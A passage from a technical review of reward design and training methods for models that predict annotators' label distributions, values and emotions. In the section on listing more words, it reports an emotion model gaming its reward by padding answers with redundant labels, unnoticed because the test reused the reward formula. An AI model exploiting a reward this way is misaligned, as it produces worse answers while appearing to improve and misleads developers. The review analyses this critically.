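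But the models often predicted that everyone would agree on items that looked simple, when people had split. In one exchange, someone recalls how much old coins used to buy, and another person replies, "How old are you?" More than half the annotators found the reply ironic. Ignatev and colleagues suspect that the models rely too much on common sense. Their method may also be responsible, because it takes the most probable label for each person. If each of five annotators had a 60% chance of calling a reply ironic, the system would predict a 5–0 vote, although 3–2 is the most likely result.

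The team also trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to predict the distributions directly, penalizing it by the earth mover's distance. It did almost as well as GPT-4o on sarcasm (0.80) but worse on Par (1.59). Ignatev and colleagues point out that four people can choose at most four points on an 11-point scale, so the recorded distribution is a poor estimate of what a larger group would say. A smoother prediction may be closer to the larger group's distribution and still get a worse score.

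### Training on the distribution

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, tested whether a classifier does better when its target is the distribution of annotators' labels instead of the majority label. In both cases they trained the same kind of classifier with cross-entropy, on top of existing text and image models that they left unchanged. They measured the result with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the average cross-entropy is above its lowest possible value. It is 0 when the model's predicted probabilities exactly match the annotators' shares.

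| Dataset | Accuracy, majority target | Accuracy, distribution target | KL, majority target | KL, distribution target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous images | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |

ChaosNLI has 3,113 pairs of texts, each with labels from 100 people. The accuracy gain on this dataset is statistically significant, but the small differences on the other two are not. All three reductions in divergence are significant. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32%, but the figures in the table are 32% for images, 13% for ChaosNLI and 16% for politeness, which average about 20%.

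Accuracy here means agreement with the majority label, so training on that label brought no advantage even on the measure that should favor it. A plausible reason is that a majority vote erases the difference between a 51/49 item and a 99/1 item, while the distribution lets the classifier give more weight to the 99/1 item. The classifiers were still poor at predicting where people disagree. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the spread of the model's probabilities and the spread of the annotators' labels rose from 0.13 to only 0.28.

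The politeness labels are degrees of politeness, so Singh and colleagues could have used closeness as well, which cross-entropy ignores.

### Rewards for matching the annotators

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, used reinforcement learning for the same purpose. Their model writes a probability for each label, and the reward is

r = H × (1 − D)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' shares. To calculate it, one averages the two distributions, finds the KL divergence of each from that average (with logarithms to base 2), and takes the square root of the mean of the two. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no label in common. H measures disagreement. It is 0 if the annotators were unanimous and 1 if they chose every label equally often.

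In one ChaosNLI item, the premise is that economists grew tired of clever analyses and turned to data collection, and the hypothesis is that they grew tired of data collection and clever analyses. Annotators split 45/17/38 between entailment, neutral and contradiction, so H is 0.94. Before training, the model put 100% on contradiction, which would earn 0.33. After training, its output was 20/50/30, which earns 0.64. Wu and colleagues present this as an example of success, and the output does now reflect that people could disagree. But it puts half the probability on neutral, the label the fewest annotators chose.

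Wu and colleagues compared this reward with a majority-label reward, which equals the probability the model states for the majority label. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on ChaosNLI and on two emotion datasets, MSP-Podcast (speech) and GoEmotions (Reddit comments). The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance (lower is better) and the F1 score, which measures how well the model predicts the majority label and counts rare and common labels equally.

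| Dataset and measure | No training | Majority-label reward | SHALA-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI, distance | 0.375 | 0.477 | 0.181 |
| ChaosNLI, F1 | 0.473 | 0.650 | 0.758 |
| MSP-Podcast, distance | 0.640 | 0.580 | 0.544 |
| MSP-Podcast, F1 | 0.266 | 0.233 | 0.301 |
| GoEmotions, distance | 0.681 | 0.542 | 0.465 |
| GoEmotions, F1 | 0.345 | 0.591 | 0.589 |

On ChaosNLI, the majority-label reward made the model better at naming the majority label but worse at matching the distribution of annotators' labels. This is expected, because the reward is the linear score that Gneiting and Raftery criticized for encouraging false certainty. The harm was greatest on the most disputed items. On another measure, where 1 means perfect overlap with the annotators' distribution, the trained model scored 0.970 on items with little disagreement but 0.693 on the most disputed items, compared with 0.844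 on those same disputed items without any training.

The results on emotions are weaker. The majority-label reward lowered the distance on these datasets, probably because the untrained model was wrong so often that the benefit of naming the right emotion more often outweighed the harm of false certainty. SHALA-LLM lowered the distance further on both datasets, but its F1 score on GoEmotions was no better. Emotion recognition resembles judging values more than NLI does, since it has more labels and fewer annotators per item (5 to 12 in these datasets, against 100 in ChaosNLI). The modest gains on emotions are therefore the better guide to what a developer could expect with values.

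The weight H does less to increase the influence of disputed items than Wu and colleagues intend. Every answer to an item has the same H, so the weight almost cancels out when GRPO rescales the rewards. It makes a real difference only for unanimous items, which make up more than a fifth of each emotion dataset. Every reward for those items is 0, so the model learns nothing from them. On GoEmotions, a version without the weight had a lower distance (0.449 against 0.465). On ChaosNLI, the weighted version did better, with an F1 score of 0.758 against 0.686, but each figure comes from a single run, so this may be chance.

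The reward also discourages some honest uncertainty. Suppose the model thinks an item's annotators are equally likely to have split 90/10 or 10/90. Stating 50/50 earns 0.62 on average before weighting, while guessing 90/10 earns 0.64. If the reward subtracted the squared distance, 50/50 would earn 0.85 and 90/10 would earn 0.73. As with the earth mover's distance in the earlier section, whether hedging is worthwhile depends on whether the formula squares the distance.

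Developers who have comparisons instead of labels need another method, because a single reward gap can't represent disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a small set of weighted reward functions. If 60% of people prefer the explanation that ends in "Power: resources", the reward functions that score it higher should have about 60% of the total weight. Training them doesn't require knowing which annotator made which choice.

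### Does training on single right answers hide disagreement?

Models such as DeepSeek-R1 learn to reason on problems with one right answer, which might make them worse at predicting disagreement on other problems. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-R1 and related reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. The models predicted what share of annotators would call a post hateful, see a given kind of emotion in it, or prefer one of two chatbot responses.

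On items where a third to a half of the annotators were in the minority, the reasoning models won only 18% of 50 comparisons. On randomly chosen items, they were closer to the annotators' shares in 62% of comparisons but better at predicting which items people would disagree about in only 40%, which isn't a significant difference. Ni and colleagues read a sample of responses in which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart disagreed. In 85% of cases, the reasoning model's response focused on the annotation guideline and assumed everyone would apply it the same way, while the chat model's response considered people's different backgrounds.

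This is weaker evidence against reasoning training than it first appears. Ni and colleagues report ten averages for the high-disagreement items, covering five datasets, each with and without examples in the prompt. The reasoning models did worse on all ten than chat models told to think step by step. Compared with chat models that answered immediately, they did better on five and worse on five. The reasoning models may therefore only have missed the benefit that chat models get from thinking step by step. Most of the reasoning models had also learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output rather than through their own reinforcement learning. A controlled test would train the same model in two ways, as Wu and colleagues did with their two rewards.

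The high-disagreement items are also an unusual test because the minority was always between a third and a half, so a model that answered "50%" every time would never be off by more than 17 percentage points. The reasoning models' average errors ranged from 22 to 29 points. They were overconfident on items that Ni and colleagues had selected because people were split.

Two later papers report similar findings. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds on ChaosNLI that long reasoning largely determines which label a model ranks first but does much less to match its probabilities to the annotators' distribution. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) asked people and models how likely various conclusions were. Combining several models' answers brought them closer to the spread of human answers, but two groups of people were still closer to each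 other. One model, Gemini 3, wrote longer reasoning on questions where people were less certain (a correlation of 0.50), so it seems sensitive to human uncertainty even when its answers don't show it.

In some cases, human labels helped more than any style of reasoning. On the disputed pairs of chatbot responses, Ni and colleagues trained a small classifier on the share of annotators who chose each label. Its predictions were off by 9 points on average, while the best language model's were off by 18. Predicting these shares is different from confidence calibration, because a model that is always certain of the majority label, and always right about it, is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about disagreement.

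### Popular labels and close labels

Almost all of these methods grade an answer by how many people chose it, not by how close it is to the right label, and the two measures can rank answers in opposite orders. The sanctions sentence asks allied countries to "remain united", so an annotator might reasonably choose "Benevolence: dependability", which means being a reliable member of one's group. That label is eight steps from "Power: resources", which makes it an opposite by Yeste and Rosso's definition. "Face" is only one step away, but probably nobody would choose it. A reward based on the share of annotators who chose each label would give credit for "Benevolence: dependability" and none for "Face", while a reward based on distance around the circle would do the reverse.

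For the same reason, SHALA-LLM's reward doesn't distinguish a near miss from a distant error when no annotator chose either label. With the 60/30/10 split, suppose one model states 60% for "Power: resources" and 40% for "Security: personal", which is next to the "Security: societal" that three annotators chose. Another model puts the 40% on "Universalism: concern" instead. Both earn 0.37 before weighting. Under the kernel score from the earlier section, the second model's average penalty, measured from its lowest possible value, is nearly nine times the first's. The best answer under that score is still 60/30/10, so a developer can account for both shares and closeness without accepting the compromise answer.

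Perspectivists can also argue for using closeness. With ten annotators and 19 labels, at least nine labels will get no votes, and some of those would have had supporters in a larger group. If people who choose "Power: dominance" tend to read sentences much as people who choose "Power: resources" do, then moving a little probability to neighboring labels is a reasonable guess about the missing votes. Partial credit for an unchosen neighbor would then be an estimate of how many people would have chosen it. A developer could check this estimate by asking ten people to label each text, spreading their votes along the circle, and seeing whether the result predicts the labels of another ninety people better than the raw votes do. Epstein and colleagues' posts have too few raters for this test, and ChaosNLI has enough people but only three labels. The weak link between distance and confusion in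 Yeste and Rosso's classifier suggests that the best amount of spreading would be small.

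## What happened when models were trained with credit for nearby labels?

Yeste and Rosso came closest to testing partial credit on values. They compared classifiers trained on real value labels with and without information about the circle. Other researchers have used partial credit as a reward in reinforcement learning, but for recognizing emotions.

### Training a classifier with the circle

The classifier was a small language model, DeBERTa-v3-base, whose output layer gives each of the 19 values its own yes-or-no probability. Yeste and Rosso trained it on 44,758 sentences and tested it on 14,569 sentences from other documents. Annotators found no value in about half of the sentences, and some values are far rarer than others. "Security: societal" appears in 8.6% of sentences and "Humility" in 0.24%. The classifier assigns a value to a sentence when the value's probability reaches a cut-off.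 The researchers chose the cut-off for each value using separate data.

Their main measure was Macro-F1. For each value, F1 combines precision (the share of the classifier's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the right labels that it finds). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores over the 19 values, so "Humility" counts as much as "Security: societal".

The researchers tested both circle-based methods from the earlier section on formulas: a penalty for probability far from the right value, and smoothed targets that also reward probability on nearby values. Any extra penalty could improve results, whether or not Schwartz's theory is right, so they repeated the distance penalty with the values in random order on the circle, and again with distances based on how often labels occur together. The table gives averages over five runs with different random seeds. Circular error is the distance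 penalty calculated on the true circle, so lower is better.

| Training method | Macro-F1 | Circular error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.2934 | 0.134 |
| Distance penalty, true circle | 0.2958 | 0.131 |
| Distance penalty, random circle | 0.2949 | 0.127 |
| Distance penalty, co-occurrence | 0.2945 | 0.127 |
| Smoothed targets, true circle | 0.1651 | 0.699 |

The distance penalty made no clear difference to Macro-F1. The gain with the true circle was smaller than the usual variation between seeds. The random circle did almost as well on Macro-F1 and reduced circular error at least as much. A likely reason is that the 19 probabilities don't have to add up to 1. The classifier can reduce the penalty by lowering its probability for every wrong value, wherever that value is on the circle.

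Smoothing the targets nearly halved Macro-F1. Yeste and Rosso think the soft targets in this formula were strong enough to destabilize training, and the arithmetic supports this. Even with the least smoothing they tried, the targets for a sentence with one right value add up to about 5.3, while annotators marked an average of only 1.1 values in sentences that had any. A classifier that matched those targets perfectly would have a circular error of about 0.93, so the high error in the table is roughly what training on them should produce.

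This harms rare values most. "Hedonism" is next to "Achievement" and "Stimulation" on the circle, which together are about 11 times as common. Every sentence labeled with either one gets a "Hedonism" target of at least 0.90, while a sentence that really is about pleasure gets 1, so training does little to teach the classifier to tell them apart. Different cut-offs wouldn't have solved the problem, because a measure that doesn't use cut-offs also fell by about half, from 0.235 to 0.118.

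Smoothing could be much gentler. With a smoothing constant τ of about 0.005 instead of 0.1, an adjacent value would get a target of 0.10. Yeste and Rosso didn't test anything close to that, or soft labels whose probabilities add up to 1. They repeated the experiment with another basic penalty, designed for data with many rare labels. Smoothing again did badly (0.208 against 0.283), and the distance penalty again didn't help (0.276).

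The experiment also can't show how partial credit would work as a reward. In supervised training, the classifier gets feedback on all 19 values for every sentence. It doesn't encounter the all-zero groups described in the first section, where partial credit could supply a missing signal. A method that adds little to supervised training could therefore still help in reinforcement learning.

### Applying the circle after training

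Yeste and Rosso had more success when they left training unchanged and used the circle only to choose the final labels. Their procedure, which they call a decoder, starts with how far each value's probability is above or below its cut-off, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of p / (1 − p)). It then adds at most 0.1 for each pair of chosen values within two steps of each other and subtracts 0.2 for each pair of opposites. It chooses the set of labels with the highest total.

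These adjustments are small. Suppose the cut-off for a value is 30% and the decoder has already chosen one other value. The cut-off falls to 28% at the lowest if the two values are neighbors, and rises to 34% if they are opposites. The decoder changed the labels of only 357 test sentences, or about 2.5%.

For the sanctions sentence, the decoder added the right label, "Power: resources", without removing "Power: dominance". For the sentence about the retirement age for women, the classifier had correctly predicted "Power: dominance" but also "Benevolence: dependability" and "Universalism: concern", which the decoder removed. Such improvements can't have been typical, since Macro-F1 rose only from 0.2934 to 0.2943.

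A measure of how well the labels fit the theory did improve, falling from 0.563 to 0.548 (lower is better). With a random circle or co-occurrence distances, it stayed at about 0.563. Yeste and Rosso conclude that the benefit depends on the true order of the values. But the measure is based on the true circle, so a decoder that uses a random circle had little chance of doing well on it. On macro-F1, which doesn't depend on the circle, the three decoders scored 0.2943, 0.2935 and 0.2935.

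The measure is also odd because it adds together the share of wrong labels that are opposite to the right ones, the share that are near misses, and the correlation between distance and confusion. A near miss therefore counts against the classifier as much as an opposite error, and an error in between counts less than either. The share of opposite errors fell by only 0.2 percentage points, and the share of near misses rose by 0.4. Nearly all the improvement came from the correlation, which went from −0.137 to −0.154.

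Yeste and Rosso explain the contrast between training and decoding by arguing that the classifier already learns good evidence for each value separately, so an extra training penalty mostly disturbs it. Separate cut-offs ignore how values relate to one another, and the decoder restores that information. This is a reasonable account of why the labels became more coherent, but it doesn't show that coherent labels are more accurate.

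They also gave a 72-billion-parameter language model a prompt that described the circle and said that nearby values usually go together. With this prompt, the model gave 1.50 labels per sentence instead of 1.07, but it was no better at finding the right ones. Its Macro-F1 fell slightly, from 0.243 to 0.240.

### Similarity inside the learner

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tests whether a learner picks up human values faster if it finds the same things similar as people do. The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office." People rated the actions from 0 to 100 for morality and for ten values, including honesty and fairness, and judged how similar the actions were to one another.

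In each of 1,000 rounds, a simple learning program then chose one of ten actions and received the human rating of that action as a reward, with a little random error. It estimated the ratings of untried actions from those of similar actions. For example, after a low rating for stealing candy, a program using human-like similarities between actions would predict low ratings for other thefts too.

Wynn and colleagues took the similarities from a range of language models. The more closely a model's similarities matched people's, the higher the ratings the program earned and the fewer immoral actions it took. This also held for 25 actions that the program hadn't tried during learning. Of the ten values, the only exception was how difficult people found an action, for which human-like similarities made no clear difference to performance on new actions. In simulations, a program that used very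 inaccurate similarities did worse than one that ignored similarity altogether.

The reward in this study gave each action its own rating, with no partial credit, and only the program's measure of similarity varied. The results support the idea that knowing what is similar helps a learner generalize about values, and they give a reason to avoid an inaccurate measure of similarity. They don't show that a developer should reward near misses.

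### An emotion wheel as a reward

In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward that accounts for how close its emotion labels are to the annotators' labels. The model takes a short video of a person, with sound and text, and lists the person's emotions using any words. Ordinary supervised training suits this task badly because it penalizes any departure from the annotators' exact words. If they wrote "happy", then "joyful" is treated as wrong, even though it means almost the same.

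To score such lists, Lian and colleagues used emotion wheels, which are charts with a few core emotions in the inner ring and more specific ones further out. The calculation has several steps:

1. Reduce different forms of a word to one, so that "happier" and "happiness" become "happy".
2. Replace synonyms with a single word, so that "joyful" also becomes "happy".
3. Replace each specific emotion with the core emotion it belongs to on the wheel.
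4. Remove duplicates, and compare the model's set of core emotions with the annotators' set using F1.
5. Repeat this for five different wheels, since psychologists don't agree on one, and average the results.

On any one wheel, two words in the same group count as identical, and two words in different groups count as entirely different, even if the groups are neighbors. Suppose the annotators wrote "worried" and the model answered "embarrassed". If two of the five wheels put both words under fear, the answer scores 1 on those wheels and 0 on the other three, for a reward of 0.4. Averaging over the wheels reduces the problem described earlier for trees, where labels on either side of a cut end up far apart. A single tree of values would lack this averaging. If a developer scored answers by Schwartz's four main groups, both "Power: dominance" and "Achievement" would get full marks for the sanctions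 sentence.

Lian and colleagues first trained their model on 31,327 clips with supervised learning. They then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with four answers per clip, on 1,000 clips that experts had labeled by hand. On 532 test clips, the emotion-wheel score rose from 62.52 to 68.39 out of 100. Supervised training on the same 1,000 clips raised it only to 62.84, so the extra data alone can't explain the gain. Reinforcement learning also added 3.3 to 7.4 points when they built the system on three other language models.

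It is less clear how much of this gain came from credit for closeness. An earlier version of the paper, *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reports scores for different combinations of rewards. When the model had to write out its reasoning before answering, the emotion-wheel reward alone raised the score by only 0.8 points, to 63.35. Adding a reward for correct format raised it to 66.49, although the format reward alone had lowered it to 59.22. Dropping the written reasoning brought the score to 68.39. Much of the improvement therefore depended on choices unrelated to how close one emotion is to another.

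The benefits didn't extend to every task. The average score rose from 68.4 to 78.9 on four datasets with a fixed list of basic emotions, but fell from 84.2 to 83.0 on four where the model had to say whether a person's attitude was positive or negative. Lian and colleagues suggest that the trained model gave nuanced emotion words where "positive" or "negative" would have been enough.

### Learning to list more words

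The model also learned to exploit the reward by giving long lists of emotion words, many of them redundant. Synonyms don't lower the score, because they are merged before counting, and each extra word is another chance to match the annotators' labels.

F1 encourages some guessing even without synonyms. Suppose the right answer contains two core emotions and the model has reliably identified one of them. If it names only that one, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. If it adds a second emotion, F1 rises to 1 when the guess is right and falls to 0.5 when it is wrong. Adding the guess therefore raises the expected F1 whenever the guess has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

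Lian and colleagues tried three penalties, each of which multiplies the reward by a number below 1 when the model lists more words than the annotators did. In the table, n is the number of words the model listed and m is the number the annotators listed.

| Multiplier when n is greater than m | Example: n = 6, m = 3 | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / (n − m + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 |
| m / n | 0.50 | 67.79 |
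| log m / log n | 0.61 | 68.05 |
| No penalty | 1 | 68.39 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists and lowered the score only slightly. Over three runs, the averages were 67.74, 68.05 and 68.00, so the differences between the penalties may be chance. Lian and colleagues prefer the second and third because the first, which is usually the strictest, led to what they call reward degradation. A flaw in the third is that log m is 0 when the annotators gave only one word, so a two-word answer gets no credit even if it contains the right word.

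The version without a penalty has the highest score in the table but gives the worst answers. The test didn't detect this because it used the same emotion-wheel score as the reward. A developer who trained a model with credit based on the circle of values and then tested it with the same formula would miss this kind of failure too. Measuring exact accuracy or having people check the answers would be a better test.

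*Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026) later included a length penalty in its accuracy reward for the same kind of task. A value classifier that may give several labels would probably need one too, particularly if labels near the right value earn credit. A model that must give exactly one label wouldn't need the penalty, because it can't pad its answer with extra labels.

A better emotion-wheel score also doesn't mean the model has better reasons for its answers. In *Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that AffectGPT-R1's reasoning mentioned about 55% of the clues that people had noted in the videos, such as a furrowed brow. When they hid the video and asked whether it showed a frown, the model could still answer yes because the voice sounded angry. It answered 54% of such questions about hidden video correctly, and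 30% of those about hidden sound. The original AffectGPT, which had no reinforcement learning, did worse on all three measures (49%, 35% and 26%), so the reward doesn't seem to have caused the problem, though it didn't do much to fix it.

### Comparisons with a binary reward

Lian and colleagues never compared their accuracy reward with one for exact matches. A word-for-word match would be too strict for free lists, but they could have given a reward of 1 only when the two sets of core emotions were identical. Without such a comparison, their results show that reinforcement learning helped, but not whether partial credit contributed.

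Li and colleagues compared binary and graded rewards on recognizing emotions in speech, where the model picks one label from a list. They used GRPO to train the same 7-billion-parameter model under each reward. Their graded reward gives neighboring emotions partial credit, which shrinks with distance from the correct emotion. The table shows overall accuracy.

| Trained on | Tested on | Binary reward | Graded reward |
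|---|---|---|---|
| MELD | MELD | 55.4% | 63.9% |
| MELD | RAVDESS | 62.1% | 66.2% |
| MELD | SAVEE | 72.4% | 74.7% |
| MELD | IEMOCAP | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| IEMOCAP | IEMOCAP | 80.0% | 83.9% |

The graded reward did better every time, and these figures count only exact answers, so the improvement isn't just credit for near misses. Li and colleagues attribute the gain on MELD, a set of clips from the TV series *Friends*, to how rarely answers earned the binary reward. About 60% of the answers earned 0 for accuracy, which made training unstable.

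The last row raises a doubt, though, because the scoring rule seems to give no credit for wrong labels on IEMOCAP. Li and colleagues calculate the similarity between two emotions as ½ × (cos(angle) + 1), using the angle between them on the psychologist Robert Plutchik's wheel, and give credit only above 0.7. The wheel has eight basic emotions, 45 degrees apart, so adjacent emotions have a similarity of 0.85, while emotions two places apart have 0.5 and earn nothing. IEMOCAP's four labels are anger, happiness, sadness and neutral. No two of the first three are adjacent on the usual wheel, and the formula sets the similarity between neutral and any emotion at 0.5.

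No wrong answer on IEMOCAP should therefore have earned partial credit, so the two rewards should have been identical, yet accuracy differed by 3.9 points. The binary run may have gone badly, since the model trained on MELD with a binary reward scored higher on IEMOCAP than the one trained on IEMOCAP. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs. If chance can produce a gap of about four points, the 8.5-point gain on MELD is still encouraging, but the smaller gains on other datasets are weak evidence.

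MELD has seven labels, and four pairs of them, such as fear and surprise, can earn partial credit on the usual wheel. In a version of the experiment without a reward for format, overall accuracy rose by 7.5 points, but the average accuracy per emotion rose by only 1.4. Most of the overall gain must therefore have come from the common emotions.

Evidence from question answering is less favorable. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) changed only the reward for a 3-billion-parameter model, from exact match to word overlap with the right answer, so that "President Lincoln" earns partial credit when the answer is "Abraham Lincoln". The model's average exact-match score on five question sets was 48.2 with the graded reward and 48.0 with the exact-match reward. The graded reward did better on two sets of multi-step questions (41.6 against 40.4, and 22.9 against 21.1), so it must have done slightly worse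 on the other three combined. This shows that a graded reward doesn't automatically help. However, word overlap is a different kind of closeness from related values, since an answer can share most of its words with the right one and still name the wrong person.

### The missing test on values

Emotion recognition is the most similar of these tasks to value judgment, because its labels are also related and annotators often disagree about them. Results from this task suggest that partial credit can help a model find the exact label when binary rewards are scarce. The results don't show that the psychological theory behind the credit matters, because neither Li and colleagues nor Lian and colleagues tried a wheel with the emotions in random order. Yeste and Rosso did train with a random order, which worked as well as the true one, but they didn't use rewards.

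A direct test would combine the two approaches. Researchers could use GRPO to train a language model to name the value in each of the roughly 20,400 training sentences in Yeste and Rosso's data that have exactly one. Some runs would use a binary reward, others would give credit for neighbors on the true circle, and a third group would give the same credit for neighbors on a random circle. Each reward would need several seeds because single runs seem to vary so much. The researchers would then count exact answers, near misses and distant errors separately on new sentences.

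The random circle is the most informative part of this design, because partial credit on any circle gives the model a signal in some groups where every answer is wrong, and that might speed up training even if the credited values are unrelated to the right one. If the random circle worked as well as the true one, developers could get the benefit without deciding which values are close. If only the true circle raised the number of exact answers, that would be the first good evidence that closeness between values helps a model learn them. If the true circle merely replaced distant errors with near misses, its usefulness would depend on how harmful each kind of error is.

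## Can partial credit hold a model at the near miss?

Partial credit is most useful when every answer in a group is wrong, because a binary reward then gives them all an advantage of 0. *SEVA* (2026) makes this argument for fact attribution, a labeling task in which a model checks claims against their sources. It also describes all the advantages as close to 0 whenever most answers are wrong, but this overstates the problem for GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in 16 is right, the standard deviation is small, so the right answer gets an advantage of +3.87 and each wrong answer gets −0.26. A binary reward can therefore work when right answers are rare, as long as the group contains at least one.

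All-wrong groups should be less common with value labels than with programs or proofs. A model picking at random from the 19 values would be right at least once in 58% of groups of 16 answers. All-wrong groups arise mainly when a model is confidently wrong, and partial credit then helps only if the wrong answers vary.

Jha and Kumar (2026), in *CADENCE*, measured how much partial credit adds on school mathematics. They trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, using a larger model as its teacher. For a right answer of 1 or more, a wrong number earned

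credit = 0.10 / (1 + |answer − right answer| / right answer)

If the right answer is 40, an answer of 44 earns a reward of 0.09 and an answer of 80 earns 0.05. An answer of 0 also earns 0.05, although it isn't a near miss. A right answer earned 0.34 to 0.45, depending on how many of the model's four attempts agreed.

Early in training, about 49% of answers were right, and partial credit raised the share with a meaningful reward to about 55%, an increase Jha and Kumar call modest. Yet removing partial credit lowered final accuracy from 69.8% to 66.3%, averaged over five runs, the largest drop from removing any one component. We can't attribute those 3.5 points to partial credit alone, because the components interact. The drops from removing each component separately add up to 18.5 points, but removing them all together lowered accuracy by only 6.7. The setting was also safe for partial credit,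 since the model was already right about half the time and a near miss earned less than a third as much reward as a right answer.

### Starting from no right answers

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested a much harder case in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They wrote programming puzzles based on an old computer game, in an invented language that no model could have seen. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of them in 128 attempts at each.

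Sun and colleagues found that the model learned nothing under a binary reward. They then rewarded the share of tests each program passed. This worked at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. The model succeeded when they started with partial credit and then switched to the binary reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the success rate jumped and ended close to 100%.

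The binary reward could take over because each step used 768 programs. Even a 0.5% success rate would yield about four correct ones. Partial credit was needed to produce the first few correct programs, but on its own it left the model stuck at programs that passed only some of the tests.

### Why training can stall

Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck this way even when the partial credit is deserved. In their example, the right answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and three bad answers have −1 each. The policy starts with the probabilities in the table, so its average reward is 0.05 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.8 − 0.45 × 1 = 0. An answer's advantage here is its reward minus this average.

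| Answer | Starting probability | Advantage | Push (probability × advantage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5% | +1.0 | +0.05 |
| Mediocre | 50% | +0.8 | +0.40 |
| Each bad answer | 15% | −1.0 | −0.15 |

The mediocre answer gets eight times the push of the right one because the policy gives it ten times as often. Probabilities must add up to 100%, so an answer becomes more likely only if its push is above the probability-weighted average, which is 0.135. The right answer's push is only 0.05, so it becomes less likely even though it has the highest reward.

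Suppose training continues until the policy gives the mediocre answer 98% of the time and the right answer 2% of the time. The average reward is 0.804. The right answer's advantage is 0.196 and its push is 0.004, a hundredth of the mediocre answer's push at the start. The right answer will eventually become dominant, but this takes longer the rarer it has become.

Suppose the mediocre answer earns −1 from the beginning. The average reward is then −0.9, so the right answer's advantage is +1.9 and the mediocre answer's is −0.1. The right answer gains probability from the first step. Shang and colleagues call this a beneficial reward error, because scoring a decent answer too low speeds up learning of the best one.

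They prove that the delay from partial credit can be arbitrarily long if the right answer starts out rare enough. The proof assumes a single prompt, tiny training steps, exact averages instead of samples, and that raising one answer's probability has no direct effect on another's. The mediocre answer's reward must also be above the policy's average at the start.

With the rewards above, the proof applies only if the right answer starts with a probability below about one in a million and the bad answers start with between 4% and 8% in total. The guarantee of "as long as you like" is also weaker than it sounds. If the right answer becomes a thousand times rarer, the guaranteed minimum time with partial credit grows about 1,700-fold and the guaranteed maximum time without it grows 1,000-fold, so the ratio between them grows only about 1.7-fold. But the simulations show clear stalls even when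 the right answer starts at 5%, so the effect seems to extend well beyond the conditions of the proof.

The same calculation works for value labels. Suppose the policy gives the sanctions sentence the right label, "Power: resources", 5% of the time and the near miss, "Power: dominance", 50% of the time. The other 17 values split the remaining 45% equally and receive no credit. The table shows how fast, in relative terms, the first two probabilities initially change for different amounts of partial credit.

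| Credit for the near miss | "Power: resources" | "Power: dominance" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.8 | −1.4 |
| 0.25 | +2.3 | +1.9 |
| 0.5 | −1.3 | +5.2 |
| 0.75 | −4.9 | +8.5 |

Above a credit of about 0.41, training at first makes the right label less likely. But the policy from the first section gave the right label 25% of the time, and for that policy the right label becomes more likely from the start at any credit below 1. A developer can therefore learn a lot about the risk by sampling the model before training and counting how often it gives the right label and the near miss.

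GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't change these signs. It would speed up the escape from a stall, because the standard deviation shrinks as one answer comes to dominate. But GRPO also works from samples, and when only 2% of answers are right, 72% of groups of 16 contain no right answer.

### Tests with language models

Shang and colleagues also tested the idea with GRPO on instruction following. Every prompt in a dataset ended with the same two constraints, such as starting with a verb. Partial credit gave 0.5 for each constraint the response met, and the binary reward gave 1 only if the response met both.

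When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could teach it only that constraint, while the binary reward could teach both. This happened with models from three families (Qwen, Llama and OLMo). In the Qwen experiment, however, the binary reward taught both constraints in only about half the runs and neither in the other half, whereas partial credit at least taught the easier one. The binary reward's result depended on whether training happened to sample enough fully correct responses.

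Some pairs of constraints showed no such trade-off. When the two constraints were about equally hard at the start, both rewards usually worked. In some other pairs, one constraint started out far easier, but the model still learned both quickly with partial credit, sometimes when it learned neither with the binary reward. Shang and colleagues chose the pairs to illustrate different outcomes, so we can't tell from the experiments how common each outcome is.

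*Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which rewards a response for the share of a checklist it satisfies, acknowledges the same risk, that partial credit rewards incomplete responses. With constraints and checklists, the model can keep what it has and add the missing part, but a model that has learned to answer "Power: dominance" has to give up that answer to reach the right one. In this respect, a single value label is closer to the theorem, where the answers compete with each other.

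Partial credit may also make little difference in the end. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a binary reward with a reward equal to the share of tests passed, keeping everything else the same. The table shows the percentage of new programming problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts. RLOO is similar to GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

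| Model and algorithm | One attempt, binary | One attempt, partial credit | 16 attempts, binary | 16 attempts, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
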